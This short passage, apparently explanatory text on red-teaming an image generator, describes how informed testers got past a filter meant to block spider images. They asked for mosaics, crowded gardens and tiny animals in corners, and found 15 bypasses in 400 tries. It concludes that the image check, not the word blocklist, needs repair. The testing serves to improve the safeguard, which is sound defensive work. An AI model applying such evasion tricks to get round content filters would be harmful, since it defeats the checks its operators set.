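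The informed testers now know about the image check, so they spend less time on synonyms. They ask for mosaics, crowded gardens and very small animals in the corners of pictures, and find 15 bypasses in 400 tries. In most of the bypasses, the spider is tiny or made of leaves. Adding another word to the blocklist would not have stopped these, so the next repair has to improve the image check.
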